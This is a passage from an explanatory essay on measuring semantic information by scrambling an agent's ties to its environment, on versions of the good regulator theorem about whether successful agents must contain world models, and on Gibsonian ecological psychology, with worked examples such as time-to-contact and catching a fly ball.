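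Martínez (2019) objected to a different assumption, that an agent learns what is useful from one signal at a time. His counterexamples involve signals that are useful only in combination. Suppose salty food is good for an animal that is short of salt and bad for one that has plenty, and unsalted food has the opposite effects. The food is salty half the time, and the animal is short of salt half the time, independently. Neither a taste receptor that tracks salt nor a sensor that tracks the body's need then carries any information about the payoff by itself. Together they carry one bit of information about it, which determines it completely. The receptor can contribute only by tracking salt, so its useful states are ones that are accurate about the food.

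Hoffman and his colleagues agree that payoffs depend on the animal's condition as well as on the world, and *Interfacing consciousness* gives this as a reason why payoffs do not generally mirror the world's structure. They could add that the animal may experience only the combined result, just as food tastes better when someone is hungry. But the animal still needs one state that varies with the salt in the food and another that varies with the salt in its body to produce that result.

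## Measuring which ties to the environment matter by breaking them

To find out whether an animal needs its sense of salt, an experimenter could disrupt that sense and see how the animal fares. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, turned this idea into a general definition. They call ordinary statistical dependence, such as mutual information, *syntactic information*. *Semantic information* is the part that a system needs to keep existing. Unlike teleosemantics, their definition ignores a system's history, so it applies to a rock or Swampman as readily as to a frog.

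### Moving birds to other forests

The definition amounts to a procedure:

1. Divide the world into a system and its environment. Choose a timescale, and say how probable each combination of system and environment is at the start.
2. Choose a *viability function*, which measures how well the system has kept itself going by the end of that time.
3. Scramble some or all of the correlations between system and environment.
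4. Run the original and scrambled versions forward and compare their viability.

Suppose some birds have hidden food in a forest and remember where it is. Moving each bird to a random forest leaves its memory intact, but the memory no longer matches the hiding places, and over the next year more of the birds are likely to die. Swapping rocks between fields for a year, by contrast, makes almost no difference to how many crumble. A hurricane depends on a constant supply of energy from a warm ocean, but if it is moved to a different warm ocean with cool air above it, it will be much the same an hour later, because it needs a certain kind of environment and no information about the particular one it is in.

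The *value of information* is the viability lost when all the correlations are scrambled:

$$\Delta V=V(\text{actual})-V(\text{scrambled})$$

It is high for the birds and close to zero for the rocks and hurricanes. It can also be negative. A mutant bacterium that senses the direction of food and swims away from it would do better if its information were scrambled.

Scrambling everything does not show which information matters, so Kolchinsky and Wolpert also consider partial scrambling, which treats some conditions of the environment as interchangeable and shuffles only those. They imagine a system with one bit of information about which of two places contains food, and 1,000 bits that have no effect on its survival. The *amount of semantic information* is the least information that can remain without changing viability, which is one bit for this system. *Semantic efficiency* is that amount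 divided by the total, or about 0.1% here. The *semantic content* of a state is how probable it makes each condition of the environment once the useless correlations are removed.

### Food in one of five places

Kolchinsky and Wolpert worked through a small example in which food is equally likely to be in any of five places in a row. An agent starts in the middle, knows exactly where the food is and moves towards it. It can eat food in its own place or an adjacent one, and it dies if it goes too long without eating.

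The agent has $\log_2 5\approx 2.32$ bits of information about the food. But if the food is in place 2, 3 or 4, the agent can eat it immediately, so it does not matter which of the three it is. Shuffling those places leaves

$$\tfrac15\log_2 5+\tfrac35\log_2\tfrac53+\tfrac15\log_2 5\approx 1.37\text{ bits}$$

When the food is in place 2, an observer could learn its exact location from the agent's internal state, but the state's semantic content is only that the food is equally likely to be in place 2, 3 or 4.

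A second agent has the same information but moves away from the food.

| | Moves towards food | Moves away from food |
|---|---|---|
| Total information | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Semantic information | 1.37 bits | 1.37 bits |
| Semantic efficiency | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Value of information | 22.1 bits | −13.7 bits |

The values in the last row are in bits because Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure viability as negative entropy. A system has low entropy if it is likely to be in one of a small number of states. A living thing must have low entropy because far more arrangements of its atoms would leave it dead than alive.

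They suggest that a system can misrepresent the world by having information with negative value. This is hard to accept, because the second agent's record of the food's location is perfectly accurate. The agent goes wrong in how it acts on that record, which Baker and colleagues would call misuse.

The definition also does not handle ordinary errors well. Suppose an agent needs all the information from the detector that is right 90% of the time. The semantic content of the detector's "hot" state is a 90% chance of heat and a 10% chance of cold. If the detector enters that state when the environment is cold, nothing in the content is false, because it already allowed for cold. Scrambling can identify the distinctions an agent relies on, but it does not provide a condition for when a state is accurate.

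### A forager with a noisy sensor

In the five-place example, the agent has all its information at the start. To measure information that an agent picks up as it goes along, Kolchinsky and Wolpert use *transfer entropy*. With $X_t$ as the state of the system at time $t$ and $Y_t$ as the state of the environment, it is

$$I(Y_t;X_{t+1}\mid X_t),$$

the amount that the environment's present state tells us about the system's next state, beyond what the system's present state already does.

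Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, used this measure to study a simulated agent looking for food. The agent moved around a square world 100 units across with about 1,000 pieces of food, which decayed while new ones appeared at random. It travelled in a straight line at constant speed and burned fuel at a constant rate. It started with half a tank, and each piece of food added a tenth of a tank. It could detect food up to four units away and collect it from one unit away. When it detected food, the agent turned towards the food once and kept that heading until it had eaten something.

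The researchers then added noise to the sensor. At noise level $\eta$, the agent's heading could be wrong by any angle up to $180^\circ\times\eta$ in either direction, with all errors in that range equally likely. The information it received about the direction of the food was

$$\log_2\frac{1}{\eta}\text{ bits}$$

With noise of 1, the agent's heading was random and it received no information. Noise of 0.25 limited its heading to a quarter of a circle, which left 2 bits of information. Sowinski and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels and measured the agent's viability by its average lifetime.

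Small amounts of noise made almost no difference to how long the agent lived. Beyond a certain level, its lifetime fell sharply. The researchers call this level the *semantic threshold*, and they worked out where it lies using geometry. Let $R$ be the distance at which the agent detects food and $r$ the distance at which it can collect it. If the food is at distance $R$ and the agent's heading is wrong by an angle $\theta$, it will pass the food at a distance of $R\sin\theta$. It collects the food if this is no more than $r$. The agent therefore never misses as long as its largest possible error satisfies this condition, which gives a critical noise level of

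$$\eta_c=\frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{r}{R}$$

With $r=1$ and $R=4$, the largest safe error is about 14.5°. The critical noise level is 0.08, which corresponds to 3.6 bits. An agent with more information than this reaches the same food by a slightly shorter path. At a noise level of 0.25, errors can be as large as 45°, and an agent heading for food at the edge of its range hits it only about a third of the time. When it misses, it continues straight until it runs into something else, and it may starve first.

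The threshold did not change when the researchers varied the agent's speed, had it search by random walks or other patterns, or measured viability by median lifetime. The value of the information did depend on speed. A fast enough agent can survive almost indefinitely with random headings because it finds plenty of food by chance, while a very slow one dies early even with a perfect sensor.

The threshold is less exact than the formula makes it look. An agent that is 10° off course has to travel 3.22 units instead of 3 to collect food at the edge of its range, so even small errors make it use a little more fuel. Read literally, Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition counts every bit as semantic, and the number of bits grows without limit as the noise approaches zero. The threshold is meaningful only if we ignore small losses. The threshold also depends on the agent taking a single bearing on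 each piece of food. If the agent could correct its course on the way, it could probably manage with a much noisier sensor.

### Bacteria, planets and worn knees

Brand, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Information in MC*, made the tolerance for small losses explicit by allowing viability to fall by up to 10%. They simulated a bacterium on a 10-by-10 grid. It could count up to nine nutrients on its own square and those around it, and it moved straight ahead unless the count fell or was zero, when it moved at random. To break the tie gradually, they limited how high it could count and recorded the percentage of bacteria still alive after 200 steps.

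The bacterium needed to count only to three when food was scarce, but to four when it was more plentiful, because a lower limit then often hid the difference between a good place and a better one. With plentiful food, survival levelled off once the bacterium had enough information, as it did for the forager. When food was scarce, survival rose roughly in proportion to information with no clear plateau, so the amount of semantic information depends heavily on whether the researcher tolerates a loss of 10% or 5%.

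Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Life*, list other applications, including networks of coupled oscillators and a model planet whose daisies help regulate its temperature. *Exo-Daisy World* (2024) reports a plateau in the planet model but does not claim a strict threshold, because it did not include a full set of scrambled runs. These are all simulations. Laboratory tests, for instance with synthetic cells, are still mostly proposals.

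Applications to artificial agents are rare. *Nociception as a Control Primitive* (Maass, 2026) may be the closest. It compares agents with and without a particular tie, though it does not use Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measures. The tie is a pain-like signal that an agent receives while doing work that damages its body. In simulations of 2,000 floor layers, whose knees wore out at different and unknown rates, agents without the signal had to stop work at an average age of 55.2. Those that received the signal, remembered it and switched to gentler tasks worked until 59.6. Without the memory, the signal added only about one year. A simulated care robot stayed in service for 323 months with the signal and 51 without it, but memory shortened its service by 34 months.

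The 4.4 extra years are relative to agents that had no signal and no other way of knowing which work was gentle. Maass also found that the same signal added only 0.65 years when training across many simulated lives had already taught the agents a cautious schedule.

Scrambling raises a similar problem. A food-caching bird in the wrong forest wastes time searching the places it remembers, but a bird that could never remember its caches would presumably have found another way to feed itself. Scrambling therefore measures how much an agent loses when a tie it relies on suddenly fails, which may be much more than it gained from having the tie.

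### Choosing what counts as success

Scrambling the information a thermostat's metal strip carries about the room would not make the thermostat wear out noticeably sooner. The strip therefore carries almost no semantic information about the room, measured by the thermostat's own survival. It may carry more if measured by the survival of the whole house, because a house may freeze and its pipes may burst if the heating doesn't respond to the weather.

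The result also depends on when survival is measured. The birds would be about equally likely to survive the first hour in either forest, and after a century they would all be dead in both. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025), which applies the definition to the release of medicines, also stresses that the result depends strictly on the moment chosen.

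Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that researchers could choose the boundary, timescale and starting conditions that give the most semantic information, and could use the same method to find agents in a physical system, but they left this for future work. Choosing this way would be less arbitrary, though researchers would still have to decide which measure to maximise.

They also need a viability function, and accounts differ about where it comes from. Sowinski and colleagues call viability "endogenous", and Bartlett and colleagues, who include Kolchinsky, say it is not imposed from outside. But in their original paper, Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that the scientist chooses it. They argue that it is still less arbitrary than an ordinary goal, because it must be defined for any physical system and because an agent almost always has to survive to achieve anything else.

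The original paper is more convincing on this point, since different measures of "keeping going" can disagree. Low entropy is necessary for life but does not guarantee it, and a human and a rhinoceros both have it. Survival and reproduction can also conflict. A Pacific salmon follows its sense of smell back to the river where it hatched, where it breeds and dies. Scrambling its sense of smell might help it live longer, but the fish would probably leave no offspring. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) accepts that different situations call for different viability functions, such as the energy an agent expends or its stock of a nutrient like phosphorus.

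Survival is an especially poor standard for many artificial agents. A chess program keeps running whether it wins or loses, so its information about the board has no value for its survival. A bomb-disposal robot would last longer if it could not find bombs, so the information it was built to collect has negative value by this standard.

The obvious solution is to replace survival with success at a task. McGregor (2025), in *Embodied Sensorimotor (Hyper)intensionality*, does this in a thought experiment. Alice swallows a capsule with a number written inside it, then hears the same number and has to multiply it by 317. Her stomach now carries as much information about the number as her brain does. Scrambling the number in the capsule would not affect her answer, but scrambling her memory of it would, so the procedure correctly separates the useful correlation from the useless one. Djordjevic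 (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, gets a similar result with toy agents. An agent that stores one relevant bit has one bit of useful information, and so does an agent that also stores an irrelevant bit. An agent that stores only the irrelevant bit has none.

McGregor also points out a limitation, which is that the amount of semantic information does not reflect how usable the format is. Once Alice has heard the number, her state carries all the information needed for the answer, but she cannot say the answer until she has done the multiplication. The amount of semantic information is the same before and after she multiplies.

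Replacing survival with a task also removes much of the definition's appeal. Kolchinsky and Wolpert objected to earlier measures based on assigned goals because the information they measure has meaning for the scientist who assigns the goal, "rather than for the system itself". The same objection applies if the bomb-disposal robot's information matters only because people want to find bombs.

Some researchers avoid choosing a goal. Bartlett (2024), in *Causal Leverage Density*, extends the method of intervention so that it no longer prioritizes any subsystem's survival. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) measures how predictably sensing, action and outcomes are connected in simulated robots and language-model agents, without using rewards or the meaning of what these systems process. Such a measure can detect a change in an agent's connection to its surroundings, but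 judging whether the change is for the worse requires a further standard.

An agent's survival can also depend on its task. Maass's care robot, for example, goes out of service when its certification lapses, so information that helps it stay certified has value even by Kolchinsky and Wolpert's original standard. But the information has this value only because of the certification rules people chose, and changing those rules could make it worthless without any change in the robot.

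## Whether successful control requires an internal model

Researchers can measure how much a particular agent depends on its ties to its environment by breaking them. Others have tried to prove more generally that any agent that controls its surroundings well must contain a model of them. The most famous attempt is Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). They concluded that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment if it is to regulate efficiently for its owner's survival. The paper remains influential, but Conant and Ashby proved much less than they claimed in its title.

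### What Conant and Ashby proved

Conant and Ashby's theorem involves a system's state $S$, a regulator's action $R$ and an outcome $Z$ that depends on both. They counted a regulator as successful if it minimizes the entropy of $Z$, making the outcome as predictable as possible.

Suppose the weather is cold, mild or hot equally often. A device can heat a room, cool it or do nothing, and the room is comfortable if the device heats in cold weather, does nothing in mild weather and cools in hot weather. One device gets mild and hot weather right, but in cold weather it heats only half the time and otherwise does nothing. The room is then comfortable five-sixths of the time and cold the rest, so the entropy of the room's state is 0.65 bits. If the device always heated in cold weather, the entropy would be zero.

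The general proof works the same way. If a regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another while the system is in the same state, it can lower the entropy by sticking to whichever outcome is more common overall. An optimal regulator can therefore randomise only between actions that have the same outcome, such as switching on either of two identical heaters. Conant and Ashby regarded this as unnecessary complexity. A regulator without it always does the same thing when the system is in the same state, so its action is a function of that state:

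$$R=h(S)$$

They called such a regulator a model of the system. They also admitted that some optimal regulators are needlessly complex and therefore not models, so their title is too strong even by their own definition.

The definition is also very weak. A cellar may stay at 12°C in all weathers unless someone heats or cools it. Its best regulator always does nothing, which is a constant function of the weather, so the regulator counts as a model of the weather. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* makes this objection to counting constant functions as models. It also gives the example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F (177°C), which is a good regulator in Conant and Ashby's sense because the temperature is predictable.

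Wentworth's *Fixing the good regulator theorem* (2021) adds that the proof lets the regulator observe the system's state directly, so the regulator has nothing to reconstruct. At most, the argument supports the claim that an optimal regulator without needless randomness behaves as if it first works out the state and then acts on it, and a quite different mechanism could produce the same behaviour. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) describes the theorem's premises as very unlikely to hold in real settings. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) still accepts that regulation requires an internal model, and denies only that having one makes a regulator conscious.

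A related result from control engineering, the *internal model principle*, is more convincing in the cases it covers. Suppose a device has to cancel a steady hum. Once it succeeds, its microphone picks up nothing, so it must keep producing the right sound wave without input to guide it. It can do this only if some part of it oscillates at the same frequency as the source of the hum.

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, set out the assumptions behind one general version of the principle. One is that the controller stops depending on feedback once it has reached its target. This fits the hum but not an ordinary thermostat, which must keep reacting to hold a room within a degree of the setting. Another, which Baltieri and colleagues found hard to justify, is that once the system has settled, the state of the environment determines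 the state of everything else, including the controller.

### Remembering for a decision that comes later

Wentworth proposed conditions under which a regulator must use a model. In his version, the regulator receives some information $X$ about the system and keeps a summary of it, $M$, before it learns which decision it has to make.

For example, a hiker hears a forecast of the chance of rain, writes a note and cannot check the forecast again. If the only decision is whether to take an umbrella, and an umbrella is worth carrying when the chance of rain is above 50%, the note can be just "yes" or "no". But the hiker may instead face any of a wide range of decisions, each with its own threshold. If at least one threshold lies between 60% and 70%, a forecast of 60% and a forecast of 70% lead to different choices, so the note has to distinguish them.

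Wentworth proved that the summary must correspond one-to-one with the probability distribution of the system's states given $X$. The proof requires that any difference in that distribution changes the best choice in some possible decision, and that the summary contains no more information than the decisions need. The hiker's note would record the chance of rain but not which radio station broadcast the forecast.

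This comes much closer to the claim in Conant and Ashby's title, because it concerns the regulator's internal states as well as its behavior. But a one-to-one match does not determine a format, so the hiker could write the note in any code. The argument also depends on the hiker being unable to get the information again. An agent that can keep checking its surroundings may not need a note, which is roughly what the roboticist Rodney Brooks meant when he said that the world is its own best model.

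### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

Virgo and colleagues' *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* attributes a model to every successful regulator, including very simple ones, by redefining what it means to have one. An agent has a model, in their sense, if an observer can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs about its environment.

They start with a *good set*, which contains the combinations of agent and environment that count as success. Take the thermostat with its dial at 20°C, in an ordinary room with no lamp beside it. Suppose the room warms by one degree per step when the heat is on and cools by one degree when it is off, and that success means keeping the room between 19 and 21. From a suitable start, the device and the room go through four combinations repeatedly:

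| Now | Next |
|---|---|
| Heat on, room at 19 | Heat on, room at 20 |
| Heat on, room at 20 | Heat off, room at 21 |
| Heat off, room at 21 | Heat off, room at 20 |
| Heat off, room at 20 | Heat on, room at 19 |

These four combinations are *forward-closed*, meaning that each leads only to another of the four. A *regulating set* is a non-empty, forward-closed collection of combinations that lies entirely within the good set. The good set can also contain combinations that lead to failure, such as the heat being on when the room is already at 21, which takes the temperature to 22. An agent is a good regulator if it has at least one regulating set, because once it is in that set it will keep succeeding forever.

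The observer can now read beliefs off the regulating set, $R$. When the agent is in state $x$, the observer interprets it as believing that the environment is in one of the states that $R$ pairs with $x$:

$$\psi(x)=\{\,y : (x,y)\in R\,\}$$

The thermostat's "on" state becomes the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and its "off" state becomes the belief that the room is at 20 or 21.

These beliefs also have to change sensibly as evidence comes in. Someone who knows that the room is at 19 or 20 and that the heat is on can work out that the next temperature will be 20 or 21. If the thermometer then reads 21, only 21 remains possible. When the thermostat switches to "off" at this reading, its new belief, 20 or 21, includes the right answer but is less precise. Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget information in this way, as long as it never rules out a possibility that correct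 reasoning would leave open.

The same argument works for every good regulator. If the agent's present state allows the environment's present state, the pair is in $R$. The next pair is then also in $R$, so the agent's new state allows the environment's new state. Since $R$ lies within the good set, the agent's beliefs always imply that it is succeeding. Virgo and colleagues also proved the converse, so being a good regulator is equivalent to having an interpretation of this kind.

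The proof is short because the beliefs are the regulating set described in another way. For the same reason, the theorem applies widely but implies little about what is inside an agent. A doorstop, for example, has only one internal state. If it succeeds in holding a door open, an observer can interpret it as believing that the door and its surroundings are in one of the states from which the door will stay open. That belief may be complicated, but it never changes, so the model is *trivial*. A detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects also has beliefs on this account, but they depend on what the detective finds out. The thermostat is between the two, because its beliefs change but have only two possible values.

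An observer has to decide where the agent ends and the environment begins, what the agent is trying to do, and which regulating set describes how the agent does this. Virgo and colleagues accept that different observers may attribute different beliefs to the same device. They compare their approach to Dennett's, since the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real even though nobody has to adopt that interpretation.

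These choices determine whether the thermostat beside the lamp is mistaken. The thermostat keeps the room between 13 and 15 degrees. An observer who treats that range as the goal, and includes the lamp in the model, can interpret "on" as the true belief that the room is at 13 or 14. The theorem also allows an observer to interpret the device by its behaviour in a room without a lamp, in which case "on" is the false belief that the room is at 19 or 20.

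While an agent stays within the regulating set for its actual environment, the beliefs that the theorem attributes to it are always true. To say that the agent has made a mistake, an observer needs a reason to interpret it relative to some other environment, such as the one its designer had in mind or the one in which it evolved. The theorem does not specify which environment to use. It also assumes that the agent and environment are deterministic and that the agent never fails once it is in the regulating set. Virgo and colleagues say it is not obvious how to extend the result to random processes.

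### What an agent's choices reveal

Observers learn more from agents that can pursue many different goals. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) considered an environment with a finite number of states, in which taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. They use "world model" to mean an estimate of these *transition probabilities*, which can be used to predict how the environment will change. The term does not cover a record of the environment's present state, which their agent can always see.

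This agent chooses its actions according to a goal it is given, such as visiting certain states in a certain order. Richens and colleagues describe its competence with two numbers, $n$ and $\delta$. For every goal with up to $n$ steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best chance any agent could have. If $\delta$ is 0.5, it is at least half as likely to succeed as an ideal agent.

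An experimenter can learn about the transition probabilities by making the agent choose between two ways of succeeding. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door 70% of the time, but the experimenter does not know this. The experimenter tells the robot to turn left or right and then push the door ten times. If it turns left, it succeeds if the door opens at most $r$ times. If it turns right, it succeeds if the door opens more than $r$ times. The robot cannot affect whether a push works, so it does best by choosing the likelier result.

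| $r$ | Chance of at most $r$ openings | Chance of more than $r$ openings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% |
| 6 | 35% | 65% |
| 7 | 62% | 38% |
| 8 | 85% | 15% |

As $r$ rises, an ideal robot switches from "more than $r$" to "at most $r$" when $r$ reaches 7. From this switch, the experimenter can infer that the door opens about seven times in ten without seeing the robot push it. A robot with $\delta=0.5$ may choose the less likely result if that result is at least half as likely as the other, so it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the experimenter would learn less.

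By repeating this for every state and action, an experimenter can estimate all the transition probabilities. Writing $P$ for the true probability and $\hat P$ for the estimate, Richens and colleagues proved that

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If $P$ is 0.5 and the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, the error is at most about 0.07 for an ideal agent and 0.10 for one with $\delta=0.5$. For an agent with $\delta=0.9$, the error is still at most about 0.07 if it keeps up that performance on goals of 1,001 steps. Rare events are harder to estimate. If $P$ is 0.01, the bound for an ideal agent at 101 steps is 0.014, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent's choices may not show that the event can happen.

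Purely short-sighted agents do not need a model of this kind. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent is perfect at achieving immediate goals but may be hopeless at longer ones, observing it puts no useful limits on the transition probabilities. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work. If it pushes a door instead of pulling it, pushing must be at least as likely to work as pulling, but the chances could be 90% and 80%, or 2% and 1%.

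Richens and colleagues also tested their method on agents that fell short of the theorem's requirements. They trained the agents on records of random behaviour in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful bound on the error in the recovered probabilities. In this small environment, the average error was still low, and it fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the agents learned to handle longer goals (larger $n$) with an average failure rate of no more than 4%.

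A variant of the theorem covers agents that are wrong about their environment. If an agent's choices are nearly the best ones *according to its own model*, an experimenter can recover that model by asking the same questions. A robot that wrongly treats the door as opening nine times in ten would switch when $r$ reached 9. The experimenter could then push the door many times, find that it opens only 70% of the time, and measure how inaccurate the robot's model is. But this variant assumes from the start that the agent has a model.

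### Simpler goals and hidden states

The robot chose between broad ranges of results, each of which can come about in many ways. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, showed that much simpler choices are enough. The experimenter can ask the robot to aim for either a run of successes or a run of failures. If the door opens 70% of the time, the probability of three openings in a row is 34%, of a single failure 30%, and of four openings in a row 24%. An ideal robot therefore prefers three openings to one failure, but one failure to four openings. From these two choices alone, the experimenter can infer that the door opens between 68% and 72% of the time.

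Cifuentes also extended the theorem to agents that choose at random. For these agents, $\delta$ must be below 0.5, because an agent that chooses between the two options by tossing a coin always has at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its choices reveal nothing.

He then removed the assumption that the agent can see the environment's state. The theorem still holds, even for an agent that receives the same observation in every state. Cifuentes explains that this is because the goals still refer to the hidden states and there is no time limit. Only the agent's first choice has to be right. After that, it can wander at random until it happens to have made the required number of attempts, without knowing when it makes them. If the goals refer to the agent's observations instead, an agent that always observes the same thing can be optimal without any knowledge of the environment.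 A time limit might also make the theorem false.

The extension is therefore weaker than it sounds. An agent can meet the extension's conditions without knowing what state its environment is in, which real agents with poor sensors usually need to know. Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* deals with a more natural case. POMDPs are environments that the agent can observe only partly. If an experimenter can reset the environment and query the agent repeatedly after similar histories, an agent that is optimal for a rich enough set of goals must encode a model that predicts the agent's own *observations*.

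Other abilities require more knowledge than those covered by the original theorem. Suppose two lights always come on together. An agent can predict this, and plan around it, without knowing whether one light triggers the other. But it would need to know that to predict what happens to one light if someone unplugs the other. Richens and colleagues compare their result with a 2024 result by Richens and Everitt, who showed that agents able to adapt to a large enough range of such changes must have learned a causal model.

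### How much one goal reveals

Many agents have only one goal, so researchers cannot learn about their environments by giving them other goals. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculated how much a single optimal policy reveals about the agent's environment. The agent sees the current state, and its policy assigns one action to each state, so it uses no memory or randomness. An optimal policy gets as much reward as possible, and the reward depends only on which states the agent visits. The reward must differ between at least some states, because otherwise every policy would be optimal.

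An environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions has $m^n$ possible policies. Harwood and colleagues assume that an observer starts with no knowledge of the environment and treats every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely. They prove that almost every environment has exactly one best policy, and that each policy is best in an equal share of environments. The shares are equal because the names of the actions are arbitrary. If policy A is best in one environment, then swapping the effects of A's and B's actions in every state where they differ produces an environment in which policy B is best.

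Learning which policy is best therefore narrows the possible environments to a fraction $1/m^n$ of the original range, so the mutual information between environment $X$ and policy $\Pi$ is

$$I(X;\Pi)=\log_2 m^n=n\log_2 m\text{ bits}$$

With 10 states and 4 actions, there are about a million policies, and the best one carries 20 bits of information. The result is the same for every reward that varies between states, whether the agent maximises its total reward over a fixed period, a total that gives less weight to later rewards, or its long-run average reward.

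Twenty bits is only a small part of a full description. An environment of this size has 360 independent transition probabilities, and stating even one of them exactly could take infinitely many bits. The policy provides two bits per state, just enough to identify the best of the four actions. This also explains how an agent that cares only about its next reward can reveal something about its environment. The formula still applies to such an agent, provided it may start in any state, but its policy shows only which action is best in each state, not how likely that action is to succeed.

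The exact figure depends heavily on how little the observer knows at the start. Harwood and colleagues show that the initial probabilities need not be uniform, as long as relabelling the actions would not change them. But people usually know something about what actions do. Someone who already knows that heaters warm rooms learns little from seeing a thermostat turn one on in the cold. In many real environments, several actions also have exactly the same effect. For example, pressing any of a dozen keys may wake a computer. Harwood and colleagues can ignore such cases because they almost never occur in an environment with random transition probabilities.

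### Two robots with the same policy

All the results about transition probabilities concern what an observer can work out from an agent's choices. Suppose two robots respond identically to every goal involving the door. One stores the number 0.7 and uses it to calculate the odds. The other looks up its action in a table that engineers copied from the first robot's choices. An experimenter can recover the 0.7 from either robot, because the method uses only the policy.

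The first robot stores the information in a much more usable format. The second robot's table implies the number 0.7, but nothing in the robot extracts it, so the experimenter has to compare entries to find it. The robots also use the information differently. If an engineer changes the stored number to 0.3, the first robot's choices about the door all change together, but the second robot has no single number that would have this effect if changed. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem does not show that an agent uses its world model to plan.

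It also does not show that either robot has an accurate record of whether the door is open now. The robots can see the door, so they do not need one. A robot that had to remember the door's position after leaving the room could remember it wrongly, even if its policy implied the correct transition probabilities. Wentworth's theorem is more relevant to that kind of memory, because it concerns what information an agent must keep once it can no longer observe the system.

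A table is less plausible for an agent with very broad abilities. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their length, which supports Dennett's point that a versatile system could hardly list every case. But this is a practical argument about limited storage, and the theorem does not require such broad abilities. Its proof uses only $n$ goals for each transition probability, few enough to fit in a table.

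The difference between the robots would matter if someone oiled the hinges so that the door opened 95% of the time. Both robots would initially make the same mistakes. The first could correct its choices about the door by changing one number, while the second would need a new table.

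## Ecological psychology and control without an internal model

Both door robots stored something about the door, one as a number and the other as a table. The American psychologist James J. Gibson argued that animals often don't need to store anything like this, because the light and sound around them already contain the information they need to act. Researchers who follow him call their field *ecological psychology*.

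Gibson rejected the common view that the brain must draw on stored knowledge to work out what an image on the retina shows. Many psychologists held this view because different objects can produce the same image. In Facchin's example, from *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, a circular image could come from a small ball nearby or from one twice as large and twice as far away. Gibson replied that animals see light that changes as they and other things move, not single frozen images, and that these changes depend, by physical law, on what is there. Golonka and Wilson (2019), in *Ecological Representations*, explain his claim in terms of *specification*, meaning that each relevant property of the surroundings produces its own pattern in light or sound, so an animal that detects the pattern perceives the property. For example, when someone lifts a light box and pretends that it is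 heavy, the movements specify both that the box is light and that the person is pretending.

This is as demanding as Dretske's requirement that a signal make something certain, and it also holds only while background conditions stay the same. Even with no ball present, for example, a virtual-reality headset can produce the light that normally comes from an approaching ball.

Gibson thought that animals mainly perceive *affordances*, the actions that their surroundings make possible for them. A knee-high ledge affords sitting to an adult but not to a toddler. Affordances therefore depend on the animal's body as well as the world, but they are not in the animal's mind. Golonka and Wilson add that an animal can perceive an affordance only if some pattern specifies it, and they criticise other ecological psychologists for describing social and linguistic affordances without identifying any such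 pattern.

### Time to contact

The best-known example of such a pattern comes from David Lee, who studied with Gibson. Suppose an object of width $s$ is at distance $d$ and approaches at speed $v$. While it looks small, the angle it spans at the eye is about $\theta=s/d$, and that angle grows at a rate of about $\dot\theta=sv/d^2$. Dividing one by the other removes the width:

$$\tau=\frac{\theta}{\dot\theta}=\frac{d}{v}$$

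Dividing the visual angle an object spans by the rate at which that angle grows gives tau, the time until the object arrives. An object that spans 2 degrees and grows by 0.5 degrees a second will arrive in about 4 seconds. It could be 70 centimetres wide, 20 metres away and approaching at 5 metres a second, or twice as wide, twice as far away and twice as fast. The angle and its rate of growth are the same in both cases, so an animal that responds to their ratio can act at the right time without representing distance or speed. *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology* describes Lee's own example, a driver following a car that suddenly brakes. The driver can judge how hard to brake from how fast the car's image expands.

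Tau is exact only under restrictive conditions. *People Favour Imperfect Catching by Assuming a Stable World* lists small angles and constant speed, and *Unifying Time to Contact Estimation and Collision Avoidance across Species* adds that the object should be a rigid sphere on a direct collision course. If an object 20 metres away is approaching at 5 metres per second and accelerating by 2 metres per second every second, tau is initially 4 seconds, but the object arrives after 2.6. Tau also gives the time until the object reaches the eye, but someone catching it at arm's length needs the time until it reaches the hand.

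People do not rely on tau alone. They can judge when an object crossing their field of view sideways will reach a given point, even though its image hardly expands. Márquez and Treviño (2026) conclude from such evidence in *Mechanisms of Visuomotor Interception* that tau is neither necessary nor sufficient for judging time to contact. They regard it as one of several cues, which people weight differently in different situations.

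### Running to catch a ball

A fielder in baseball or cricket has a few seconds to reach the distant point where the ball will land. One explanation of how fielders do this is that they predict the landing point and run there. Another is that they keep watching the ball and run so that it appears to move in a certain way.

Suppose a batter hits a ball straight towards the fielder at 10 metres a second horizontally and 20 metres a second upwards. If we round gravity to 10 m/s² and ignore air resistance and the fielder's height, the ball lands 40 metres from the batter after 4 seconds. The table shows the tangent of the fielder's angle of gaze, which is the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder.

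| Fielder | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands where the ball will land | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Stands 10 m too far back | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
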